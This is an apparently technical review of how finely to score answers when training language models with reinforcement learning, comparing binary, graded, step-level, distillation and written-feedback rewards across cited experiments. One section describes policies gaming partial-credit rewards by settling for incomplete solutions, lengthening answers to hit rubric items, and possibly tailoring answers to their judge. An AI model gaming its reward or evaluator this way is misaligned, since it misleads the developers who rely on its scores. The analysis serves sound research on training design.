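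Grading a pair may not take much longer than making a simple choice. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers estimated that stating a payment added 6% to 10% to the time for each pair. If that is typical, a graded label needs to be only about a tenth more useful than a choice to justify the extra time. But the figure is anecdotal, and it leaves out the time needed to train labelers to use a scale consistently or to have several people judge each pair.

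None of these studies measured how many labels a finer scale saves for the same human effort. Most compared ways of using the same labeled pairs, and the simulations used labels that took no human time. So even if a finer scale clearly improves accuracy, developers might do better to spend the extra time it takes on more comparisons.

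## Experiments with graded scores for a whole answer

In RLHF, an episode's score usually has many levels already, because reward models give finely graded scores. The number of levels is mainly a choice when a program or a language-model judge does the scoring, and most of the experiments use that kind of training.

### Groups that produce no update

A GRPO group is silent, meaning it produces no update, if all $G$ of its answers get the same score. With a binary reward, a pass rate of $p$ and independent answers, the probability of this is

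$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

The first term covers groups in which every answer is right, and the second covers groups in which every answer is wrong.

| Pass rate | Silent groups of 8 | Episodes per group that produces an update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |
| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 90% | 43% | 14 |
| 99% | 92% | 104 |

Larger groups are more likely to provide a training signal, but they don't make successes more frequent. At a pass rate of 1%, 53% of groups of 64 provide no signal, so it takes 135 episodes on average to get a group that does.

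With a graded reward, a group of $G$ answers gives no learning signal if they all get the same score. The probability of this is $\sum_j q_j^G$, where $q_j$ is the share of answers that get score $j$. If five scores are equally common, this happens in only one in 78,000 groups of eight. But if nine in ten answers get the lowest score, it happens in at least 43% of groups of eight, however many higher scores the scale has.

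### Partial credit for medical answers

The clearest case for grading comes from *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions about the heart. Each question has a rubric that lists criteria worth different numbers of points, and a larger language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. A rubric about chest pain might give 2 points for advising urgent evaluation, 2 for saying to call an ambulance and 1 for listing warning signs. An answer that omits only the warning signs would get 80% of the points, but it would fail if only complete answers passed.

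Training used 1,000 groups of six answers. When Ahmadi and colleagues rescored all 6,000 answers as pass or fail, only 21 passed. At most 21 groups contained a pass, so at least 979 would have produced no update under pass/fail scoring. With partial credit, 62% of the answers scored above zero, and some of those that failed had earned about 90% of the points.

The strict pass mark accounts for much of this contrast. A binary reward that passed every answer scoring above zero would also have been positive for 62% of the answers. It would have treated a barely adequate answer like an excellent one, but few groups would have given no learning signal unless the zeros were concentrated on particular questions.

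Two versions of partial credit raised accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 36% to about 50%. Two rewards from earlier work on rubrics, one that added up weighted criteria and one that asked the judge for a single overall rating, reached only 40% and 41%. All four rewards were graded. Nobody trained a model on the pass-or-fail reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse that reward would have done.

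Ahmadi and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to a bonus for long rubrics, which they expect to produce larger updates on demanding questions. Their more accurate reward is

$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right),$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the share of points earned after penalties and $n$ is the number of criteria. But $n$ is the same for all six answers to a question. The bonus multiplies their scores, the group's mean and its standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels when GRPO computes the advantages. The improvement must come from something else, such as the way the reward weights criteria and penalties.

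### Scoring the share of correct steps

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using a binary reward in some runs and a graded reward in others. The binary reward checked the final answer. The graded reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Three further runs mixed the two rewards. Each run used about 186,000 episodes.

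| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The step score, which Palandye and colleagues call a process reward, is one number per answer. If three steps out of four are correct, the update treats the incorrect step the same as the correct ones. The experiment therefore tests a graded score for the whole answer, not separate credit for each step.

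The step score also uses the intermediate results in a reference solution, which someone has to write, while the binary reward uses only the final answer. Silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, probably explain less of the gain. If every problem had the average pass rate, which rose from 33% to 54% in the run with the binary reward, only 14% of groups of five would be silent at the start and 7% at the end. The true share is higher because some problems are much easier than others, but the binary reward was still quite informative.

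It is also unclear whether the policy learned better steps. On a sample of 45 test questions, 64% of its steps earned credit, compared with 77% for the policy trained on final answers and 79% for the untrained model. Only 22% of its solutions were logically valid, against 40% for the policy trained on final answers. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the reasoning as improved. Each result also comes from a single run. Accuracy fell when steps had a weight of 10% and rose again when they had none, which may mean chance alone can move a result by several points.

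Graded rewards helped a larger model on a different set of tasks. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can handle small units of text, for example by counting the letters in a word or writing a sentence with exactly 37 words. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 11.7% before training, 16.1% after training with a binary reward and 20.4% after training with a graded one. The graded reward did better even though the benchmark scores answers the same way the binary reward does.

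Almost all of the extra gain came from tasks on counting, comparing and ordering words or characters, where the average rose from 17.4% to 25.1%. On tasks about the internal structure of words and characters, it rose only from 14.8% to 15.7%. A likely reason is that wrong counts differ in how wrong they are. If the target is 37 words, a sentence of 36 is closer than one of 20, and a policy that learns to reduce the error will eventually reach 37. Wrong answers to a riddle about the parts of a Chinese character may not differ in this way. However, the comparison uses only one trained model for each reward.

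### Finer scores with little or no benefit

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) found that partial credit for words shared with the answer key made almost no difference when training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and a calculator. The binary reward required an exact match with the key. The graded reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. If the key is "New York City", the answer "New York" gets 0.8.

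Averaged over three runs and five benchmarks, accuracy was 48.2% with the graded reward and 48.0% with the binary one. The graded reward raised accuracy from 40.4% to 41.6% on one set of factual questions and from 21.1% to 22.9% on a harder set, but lowered it on school mathematics and financial calculations. When the correct answer is "3.5 million", the graded reward gives the wrong answer "4.5 million" a score of 0.5 because half the words match.

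Kumar and colleagues also used PPO. Even if all eight answers to a question fail, PPO can still make them less likely, provided its baseline network predicted some chance of success. Graded scores therefore had less room to improve training than they would have had under GRPO.

In *The Peril of Preference* (Garg and Venkatesh, 2025), a coarser scale even did better. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads two programs and rates how likely each is to be correct. The reward depends on how far the correct program's rating exceeds the wrong one's. With ratings from 0 to 10, average accuracy over 16 attempts was 37%. With only four possible ratings (−2, −1, 1 and 2), it was 56%. On other types of problems the difference was small, 50% against 53%.

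Garg and Venkatesh suggest that a fine scale produces many tiny differences in reward and therefore weak updates. This is plausible for their method, CoRPO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation. However, the policy also gave its own answers on this scale, so a coarser scale gave it fewer ratings to choose from as well as a reward with fewer levels. The coarser scale's benefit also disappeared when only one of 16 attempts had to succeed, with scores of 85% for the finer scale and 83% for the coarser one. A clean test would keep the policy's rating scale the same and round only the reward.

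### Why adding noise can help

More score levels can improve training even if they add no information. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a small random number to every score before GRPO computed the advantages, a method they call reward dithering. The noise averaged zero and was unrelated to the answer, so it gave no information about which answers were better.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding noise to the rewards (dithering) raised accuracy on MATH from 48.0% to 52.6% and on GSM8K from 89.1% to 90.8%. Policies trained with dithering for 1,000 steps did better than policies trained without it for 9,000. Dithering also sped up training for several Llama and Mistral models. Too much noise lowered accuracy, and noise made no discernible difference when a reward model supplied continuous scores.

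The effect of dithering depends on how much the scores in a group vary, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. For a reward of 0 or 1, the noise typically had a standard deviation of about 0.03. If half the answers in a group are right, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise changes each advantage by only about 0.06. If all the answers have the same score, the noise is the only difference between them, and GRPO scales it up to full-sized advantages, which makes the update random.

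Wei and colleagues argue that these random updates encourage exploration and keep training from stalling. They cite a theorem that training can be slow when rewards vary little. But in that theorem, variation helps because it distinguishes some answers from others, which independent noise can't do. Wei and colleagues themselves prove that the noise leaves the average gradient of the plain policy-gradient objective unchanged.

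Clipping may contribute, as it may have when Shao and colleagues trained models on random rewards. Dithering applies random rewards to exactly the groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. But clipping is probably not the whole explanation, because random rewards seldom helped Llama models.

Another possibility is that noise hides trivial differences. The GSM8K reward included small amounts for formatting and took off 0.001 points for each stray character at the end of an answer. Suppose eight answers are all correct, but one has ten stray characters, which lower its score by 0.01. Without noise, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so GRPO responds to the stray characters as strongly as to a wrong answer. Random noise of up to 0.1 points on the score for correctness would hide this difference. This can't explain gains on tasks whose scores have no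 such small differences.

A graded reward may also help partly by breaking ties, since GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of answers that all score the same. If a graded reward beats a binary one under GRPO, that alone doesn't prove that its extra levels contain useful information. A run that breaks ties at random would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding tied groups.

### Partial credit without better answers

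In GRPO, a graded reward can give a wrong answer a positive advantage if the other answers in its group are worse. This can't happen with a binary reward, because every wrong answer gets the lowest score. In an early batch of 512 answers from the code-judging experiment, 18% were wrong but had positive advantages, so training made them more likely.

In one of these answers, the policy called the first program's logic "flawed" and rated the two programs −1 and 1, although the first was correct and the second was not. The answer's reward was −1, whereas a more confident mistake could have received −2. The group's average was −1.125, so the answer got an advantage of +0.125 before any rescaling. The update therefore reinforced a wrong verdict because it was given with low confidence. Less confidence in a mistake is some improvement, but a policy can become less confident without getting any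 better at reading code.

CoRPO prevents this by never letting the baseline fall below the lowest reward for an acceptable answer. With that minimum at 0, the same answer gets an advantage of −1. In the first tests, CoRPO matched or beat GRPO on unfamiliar types of problems, but did no better on the type used in training. The test sets had only 98 to 196 examples, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. It remains unclear how much harm the reinforced mistakes do.

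Partial credit can also make it pay to give up on complete solutions. Suppose a cautious program reliably passes six of ten tests by handling only the easy cases. An ambitious program passes all ten 30% of the time and two otherwise, for an average of 4.4. A reward for the share of tests passed favors the cautious program, while a reward for passing all ten favors the ambitious one. In general, if the cautious approach earns a share $c$ and the ambitious one succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise earns $d$, partial credit favors the cautious approach whenever

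$$c > p + (1-p)\,d .$$

A large enough bonus for complete success can reverse this. The second reward that Ahmadi and colleagues designed gives up to 15 points for partial success and 5 more for a perfect answer. In the programming example, the cautious program would get 9 points and the ambitious one an average of 8.1. The bonus would have to exceed 8 points to favor the ambitious program.

A policy can also collect credit by writing longer answers. Palandye and colleagues trained one policy on steps and another on final answers. Despite the penalty for length, the step-trained policy's solutions differed in length from the reference solutions by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the other policy. Its accuracy still improved despite the extra steps.

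In the medical experiment, the two most successful rewards roughly doubled the time the model took to write an answer, from about 5 seconds to 10. The two weaker rewards raised it only to 6. Longer answers may be more thorough, but they also have more chances to mention something on the rubric. The same model judged the answers in training and in the final test, so the test couldn't show whether the policy had learned to tailor its answers to that judge.

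A clinician independently reviewed 56 answers from the best model and found 61% of them acceptable. The clinician rated 14% as posing a risk of serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical advice. The clinician did not review the untrained model's answers, so these figures can't show how much of the gain in rubric scores reflects medically better answers.

### When more levels help

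Graded scores can help most when nearly all answers would otherwise get the same score, as with the strict medical rubric. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly about half the time, extra score levels help only if they add information about which answers are closer to success.

An informative graded score requires information beyond whether the final answer is right. Palandye and colleagues supplied intermediate results, and a program can calculate exactly how far a word count is from its target. Counting shared words adds little information about a calculation, because numbers that look alike may be otherwise unrelated. The entropy limits imply that an overall rating from a judge helps only if the judge can tell neighboring levels apart.

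Improving the partial score must also lead toward full success, and whether it does can change during training. Credit for easy tests may help a policy that can't yet write a working program, but later it may reinforce programs that handle only the easy cases. Developers can reduce the credit for partial success as complete solutions become more common, or raise the bonus for a perfect answer.

The choice of algorithm matters because GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group. In one run, Palandye and colleagues gave step scores a weight of only 10%. But when every final answer in a group was wrong, the step scores alone determined the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the factor of 0.1, which gave them full influence. A low weight therefore doesn't keep an unreliable partial score from dominating groups in which every answer gets the same main reward.

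Finer scores can also make each episode take longer. In the medical experiment, the judge scored each criterion in a separate call, and rubrics had up to 25 criteria, so scoring one group of six answers could take 150 calls. Each training run took about 26 hours for only 6,000 episodes, and judging took most of that time. A reward that halves the number of episodes may save no time if each episode takes more than twice as long.

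Developers who already have graded scores can sometimes get much of the benefit of using them directly by choosing a better pass mark. If half the answers to a prompt pass, only 3% of groups of six will all pass or all fail and so provide no training signal. The mark has to rise as the policy improves, and it ignores differences among the answers that pass, but it also prevents GRPO from magnifying differences too small to matter.

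## Experiments with feedback on steps, on tokens and in words

A score for a whole answer applies to its good steps as well as its bad ones, however many levels the score has. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which parts of an answer deserve the credit or blame for its score. With one score per answer, training can solve this problem only by averaging over many episodes.

Feedback on each step or token, or a written explanation of what went wrong, could make much of this averaging unnecessary. But producing the extra feedback can take more labor or computation than it saves.

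### Where step-level rewards come from

The most direct source of feedback on steps is people. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had labelers mark about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and trained a process reward model on these labels. When this model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, its pick was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. The experiment tested how well the model could choose among finished solutions and didn't use the step scores for reinforcement learning.

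A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. According to Palandye and colleagues, feedback on final answers needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on steps greatly reduced errors in the reasoning steps.

Developers can reward steps without human labels by having the policy finish an answer several times from just before and just after each step. The reward is the change in the share of correct endings. If two of four continuations succeed from just before a step and none succeed from just after it, the step gets −0.5. Developers can use less compute by training a model, called a critic, to predict these shares directly.

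DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 paper. It found that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. The policy also tends to exploit mistakes in a learned step reward, and retraining the reward model takes more resources. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, but thought their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the added computation.

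### Credit for each use of a tool

Steps are easier to define when a model uses tools, because every search or calculation interrupts the text. Kumar and colleagues' method, CARL, uses these interruptions as segment boundaries. At each boundary, a critic estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and each segment's advantage is the change in that estimate.

Suppose the critic estimates a 0.3 chance of a correct final answer at the start, 0.7 after a search finds the right page, and 0.2 after the model summarizes the page badly, and the final answer is wrong. The search gets an advantage of +0.4, the summary −0.5 and the final segment −0.2. These add up to −0.3, the advantage that the whole answer would have received, but the update reinforces the good search even though the answer was wrong. The critic is trained only on whether final answers are correct, so the method needs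 no step labels.

On three sets of questions that require searching, CARL's accuracy was on average 6.7 percentage points higher than that of the best reinforcement learning baseline with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 9.6 points higher with a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model also made 53% fewer unnecessary tool calls than the baseline. Without a preliminary phase to train the critic, its accuracy on one of the three sets fell by about 9 points, so the benefit depends on accurate value estimates. CARL also trains the model to replace raw search results with its own short summaries, which may account for some of the gain.

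### Step rewards at equal cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) carefully tested DeepSeek's point about computation in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, which reports 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They gave every method the same budget, measured in both generated tokens and GPU-hours. They also fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, though they recorded them in internal files instead of a public registry.

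For their main step reward, they cut each answer at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average half as long as a full answer, so the 20 continuations contain as much text as ten answers. Continuations then make up ten elevenths of all generated text, or 91%, the share Singh and colleagues measured. They used the continuations only to calculate the step rewards and then discarded them.

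The main comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics. The result depends entirely on what the two methods have in equal measure.

| Equal amounts of | Accuracy with step rewards, compared with ordinary GRPO |
| --- | --- |
| Updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

Each update used 64 answers. With 12.25 million tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates from about 37,000 answers, while training with step rewards made 50 updates from 3,200 answers. Step rewards improved sample efficiency if one counts only the scored answers, but the continuations used far more tokens than this improvement saved.

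The gap in training time is smaller because hardware can generate continuations in large batches and training doesn't have to update the model on them. From the reported totals, an update took about 10 seconds with step rewards and 2.7 seconds without. An update with step rewards would therefore have to be about four times as useful as one without to save time, and about eleven times as useful to save tokens. Singh and colleagues estimated an update's usefulness from its noise and how closely it pointed toward higher accuracy. By this measure, an update with step rewards was 1.56 times as useful as one without.

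The deficit was smaller for versions that needed less computation. With one continuation per cut instead of four, it shrank to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. A learned critic needs no continuations, and one version with a critic finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time this version was 0.7 points behind. A further study with longer answers tested four types of step reward, using as much training time for each as for GRPO. None beat GRPO, and the closest two trailed it by 1.1 points.

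Even the lead at equal updates wasn't robust. In a separate study with a higher learning rate, adding step rewards with a low weight made no clear difference after 32 updates, and a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Throughout the high-weight runs, the step rewards pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. But the policy became much more random and moved far from its starting point, which suggests that training optimized too strongly for the step rewards.

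These results apply most directly to short answers and small models. The main experiments limited answers to 380 tokens, and 73% of the untrained model's answers reached that limit, so in every run the model was partly learning to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points instead of 14.3. The cuts also fell at fixed positions and could split a calculation.

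VinePPO, which inspired one of the variants, samples nine continuations at every reasoning step. Its developers reported that it reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Singh and colleagues adapted its way of assigning credit to their own training procedure but didn't reproduce the full method. Their matched-budget studies also didn't include a process reward model trained on human labels, which would take a large labeling effort at first but could then score each new answer without any continuations.

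Crediting individual steps could help more on long tasks, where one mistake can spoil hundreds of good steps. But sampling continuations would also take more compute. With five cuts, the continuations contain about ten times as much text as the answer, whatever its length, but cutting after each of 50 steps would raise that to about 100 times.

### Choosing prompts with a pass rate near one half

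Another way to get more from each episode is to choose prompts with a pass rate near one half, where right-or-wrong scores are most informative and few groups give no learning signal. Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts for each update and predicted each one's pass rate with a simple regression on the policy's internal activations. They trained on the six predicted to be closest to one half and two others picked at random. Predicting the pass rates required running the policy on the prompts but not generating answers.

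With the same number of tokens, using predicted pass rates to choose eight of 24 candidates raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. These gains are small, but they come from 54 and 60 pairs of runs, and they also appeared on 1,543 test problems that the earlier studies hadn't used. Choosing eight candidates at random gave no such gain, so the benefit came from the predicted pass rates.

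Avoiding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong doesn't fully explain the benefit of selection. Selection raised the share of groups with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but accuracy improved in only some of them. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems. Selection was more likely to improve accuracy when the candidate prompts had an average predicted pass rate below one half. Choosing prompts near one half then shifts training toward easier problems, whereas it shifts training toward harder ones when the average is above one half.

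Singh and colleagues arrived at this rule after seeing the first results, then tested it in six new studies. The results matched the rule in five of them. The most direct tests kept the model and the problems the same but selected prompts with a predicted pass rate near 0.25, and the gain disappeared for both models. The exception was the study of Llama-3.2-1B, where the rule predicted a gain that didn't clearly appear, so there is still no evidence that selection helps outside the Qwen family.

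Selecting prompts after generating the answers made results worse. With the same token budget, a method that discards groups with no learning signal and samples new ones lost 1.8 points, because the discarded answers used up part of that budget.

Early selection mostly helped the models learn faster at the start of training. Qwen2.5-1.5B's lead over ordinary GRPO peaked at 2.6 points, before a fifth of training was complete, and then shrank to 0.8. Qwen3-0.6B's lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training continued to twice the usual budget, and a lead that small could be due to chance. Both models reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens.

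Tuning the learning rate improved ordinary GRPO nearly as much as prompt selection did. For Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised accuracy by 1.9 points, matching prompt selection. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting at the doubled rate and gradually lowering it to zero brought accuracy to within half a point of prompt selection. Many studies of sample efficiency report gains of this size over baselines with less carefully tuned learning rates.

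### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gets detailed feedback from a second language model. The policy, here called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, uses the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

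for token $t$, where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. Suppose the student has written "7 × 6 =" and gives 42 and 44 a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. If the student writes 44, that token gets an advantage of −3.9. If it writes 42, the advantage is +0.7. The training rule is otherwise an ordinary policy gradient, and the average update brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

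The teacher's scores can locate a mistake precisely. One test question asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. A small student model treated it as pure arithmetic and gave the wrong number. The teacher's scores were lowest where the student began the phrases that led to the error. The wrong final number got almost no penalty because it followed from what the student had already written.

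An answer of 1,000 tokens thus receives 1,000 scores instead of one, and the scores come from a teacher model that can add information the student lacks. The teacher only has to score the answer, which is much faster than generating one. Training can also use short excerpts, because the student doesn't need to finish its answer.

Thinking Machines Lab built on results from Qwen3's developers, who had trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and brought the model to 67.6% on AIME 2024, while distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought it to 74.4%.

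In its own experiment, the company raised a similar model from 60% to 70% with about 150 updates. It estimated that continuing with supervised training on a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure assumes that the solutions already exist, and the higher one includes the computation needed to generate them. Both figures extrapolate a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

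In a more direct comparison with reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with the 70 the teacher had needed. Because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less computation.

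That saving applies only to the student model, because the teacher must first go through the full reinforcement learning run. If distillation uses 1% to 2% as much compute as the original run, training one teacher and ten students takes 1.1 to 1.2 times the compute of a single run, compared with ten times for training each student separately. Distillation alone saves nothing when no available model has the desired skill. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, and distillation as a shortcut to a strategy that the search has already found.

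Distillation also makes much better use of prompts. A student trained on 5,120 answers to a single mathematics problem roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. The earlier run on one problem with a right-or-wrong reward took 1.9 million episodes to reach its best score, though with a different model. In either case, a model can learn little from the problem itself, but a student can learn much about how its teacher reasons from the teacher's probabilities.

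The same method can restore lost skills. After further training on company documents, a Qwen3-8B model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised it to 83%, and the new knowledge remained.

### When a better teacher doesn't help

A teacher with higher scores isn't always more useful. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers. One was the student model itself after additional reinforcement learning. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher but hadn't had the additional training. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher and learned nothing from the second.

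Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment, using the model with additional reinforcement learning as the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, the student fell back to its level before the additional training. The same happened with the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, even though that model scored higher than the student. The researchers conclude that a teacher must have skills the student hasn't already encountered in training, and that its reasoning must be similar enough to the student's for the student to learn from it.

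The second teacher's scores, averaged over a whole answer, separated correct answers from wrong ones about as well as the first teacher's did. Li and colleagues suspect that the second teacher's scores for individual tokens pulled in conflicting directions and largely cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

Teachers also become less reliable as the student's answer gets longer. When a teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, accuracy was 37 points higher than when the student continued. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was only 2 points. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable. The savings that Thinking Machines Lab measured may therefore not extend to the very long answers for which a single score per answer is most wasteful.

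### How an error message becomes an update

When a program fails, the computer usually outputs text with details, such as the line that crashed or the input that gave the wrong result. GRPO discards this text and keeps only the score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* presents SDPO, a method that keeps the text and has the policy act as its own teacher.

The policy first writes an answer without help. The same model then sees the question together with the error message and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. It doesn't write a new one. The advantage has the same form as in distillation:

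$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ is the feedback. In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The policy writes code that counts up to and including $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Once the model has read this, the part of the code that adds 1 to the upper limit becomes much less likely, while the rest hardly changes. If the probability of that part falls from 0.9 to 0.05, its advantage is −2.9. The update changes the faulty part and leaves the correct code mostly alone.

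On 131 competitive programming questions, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with a well-tuned version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. Recalculating the probabilities added little time because it doesn't require generating new text. Training and evaluation appear to have used the same questions, with a random half of the unit tests available during training, so the result is weaker evidence of how SDPO performs on unfamiliar problems.

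Error messages explain only part of the gain. SDPO also shows the model a correct answer from the same group, if there is one, as an example. After 60 updates, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct answers alone and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone did about as well as GRPO's right-or-wrong scores. A correct answer from the same group adds no outside information beyond its score, but comparing it with a failed answer can help the model find the mistake.

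To test the value of credit for individual tokens, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per answer. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both the richer feedback and the finer credit helped.

SDPO also worked in science and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B took 50 minutes with SDPO to reach the accuracy it reached in five hours with GRPO. In biology, however, GRPO was about 3 points ahead after five hours with both models.

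In theory, written feedback has its clearest advantage when the policy never succeeds, because the policy can still use each error message to rule something out. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions to programming questions that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts.

The method depends on a model that can understand its own mistakes. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

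### Failures of self-distillation in mathematics

Other researchers have had much less success with SDPO in mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, giving the self-teacher correct solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

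They trace the damage to a difference in confidence. Without help, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem, including 182 uses of words such as "wait" and "maybe". When it could see a solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, with nine such words. A student that imitates this style stops checking its work, even though it can't see the solution that made checking unnecessary.

A simpler experiment supports this account. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written while it could see the solutions, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they used 800 correct answers it had written without help, its accuracy was 51.0%. Feedback can therefore be accurate on every token and still give the model a harmful habit.

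Two other teams saw similar failures. In *STEPS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO, and its accuracy on validation problems fell 18 to 19 points from an early peak, while GRPO stayed stable under the same conditions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that the score of Qwen3-8B-Base dropped to zero within 20 updates. These tests all used mathematics, and the self-teacher in Kim and colleagues' experiments saw solutions instead of error messages, so it remains unclear whether SDPO's results on programming would hold up in an independent test.

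Self-distillation seems safer when its use is limited. Wang and colleagues applied it to at most a quarter of the tokens in an answer, in passages that another model had marked as important. They gave the self-teacher only a short diagnosis, such as a missed case, and phased out its guidance by update 40. The rest of the training used ordinary GRPO. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks by 2.8 points over GRPO alone. When the policy marked the passages itself, the gain was 1.9 points and training took an estimated 2.7% longer. A 3-billion-parameter model had a higher average score after 40 updates with this method than after 325 with GRPO alone.

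Combining the two signals in other ways has given mixed results. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses GRPO for correct answers and self-distillation for wrong ones, but in Wang and colleagues' runs this method declined much as SDPO did. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces the self-teacher's influence over time. Its method was ahead of GRPO within 50 updates and reached its highest rewards several hundred updates earlier than GRPO did.

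### Rewriting the prompt instead of the model

A critique can also improve a system without changing the model's parameters. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short instruction and has the model try a few tasks. A language model then uses the attempts, the scores and any written feedback to identify what went wrong and propose a revised instruction. If the new instruction does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. Each later round builds on an instruction from the pool that is the best so far on at least one task, which keeps the search from getting stuck on one approach.

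One task was to find documents that together answer a question. The original instruction was only to read specified text and write a search query. GEPA's version added that the first search usually covers only part of the question. For example, if that search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the next query should name the region. A rule like this can apply to every later question, whereas policy gradient training would have to produce the same behavior through many small changes in probability.

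With Qwen3-8B, GEPA did better than GRPO on five of six tasks.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO, 24,000 episodes | GEPA | GEPA's episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
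| AIME 2025, mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
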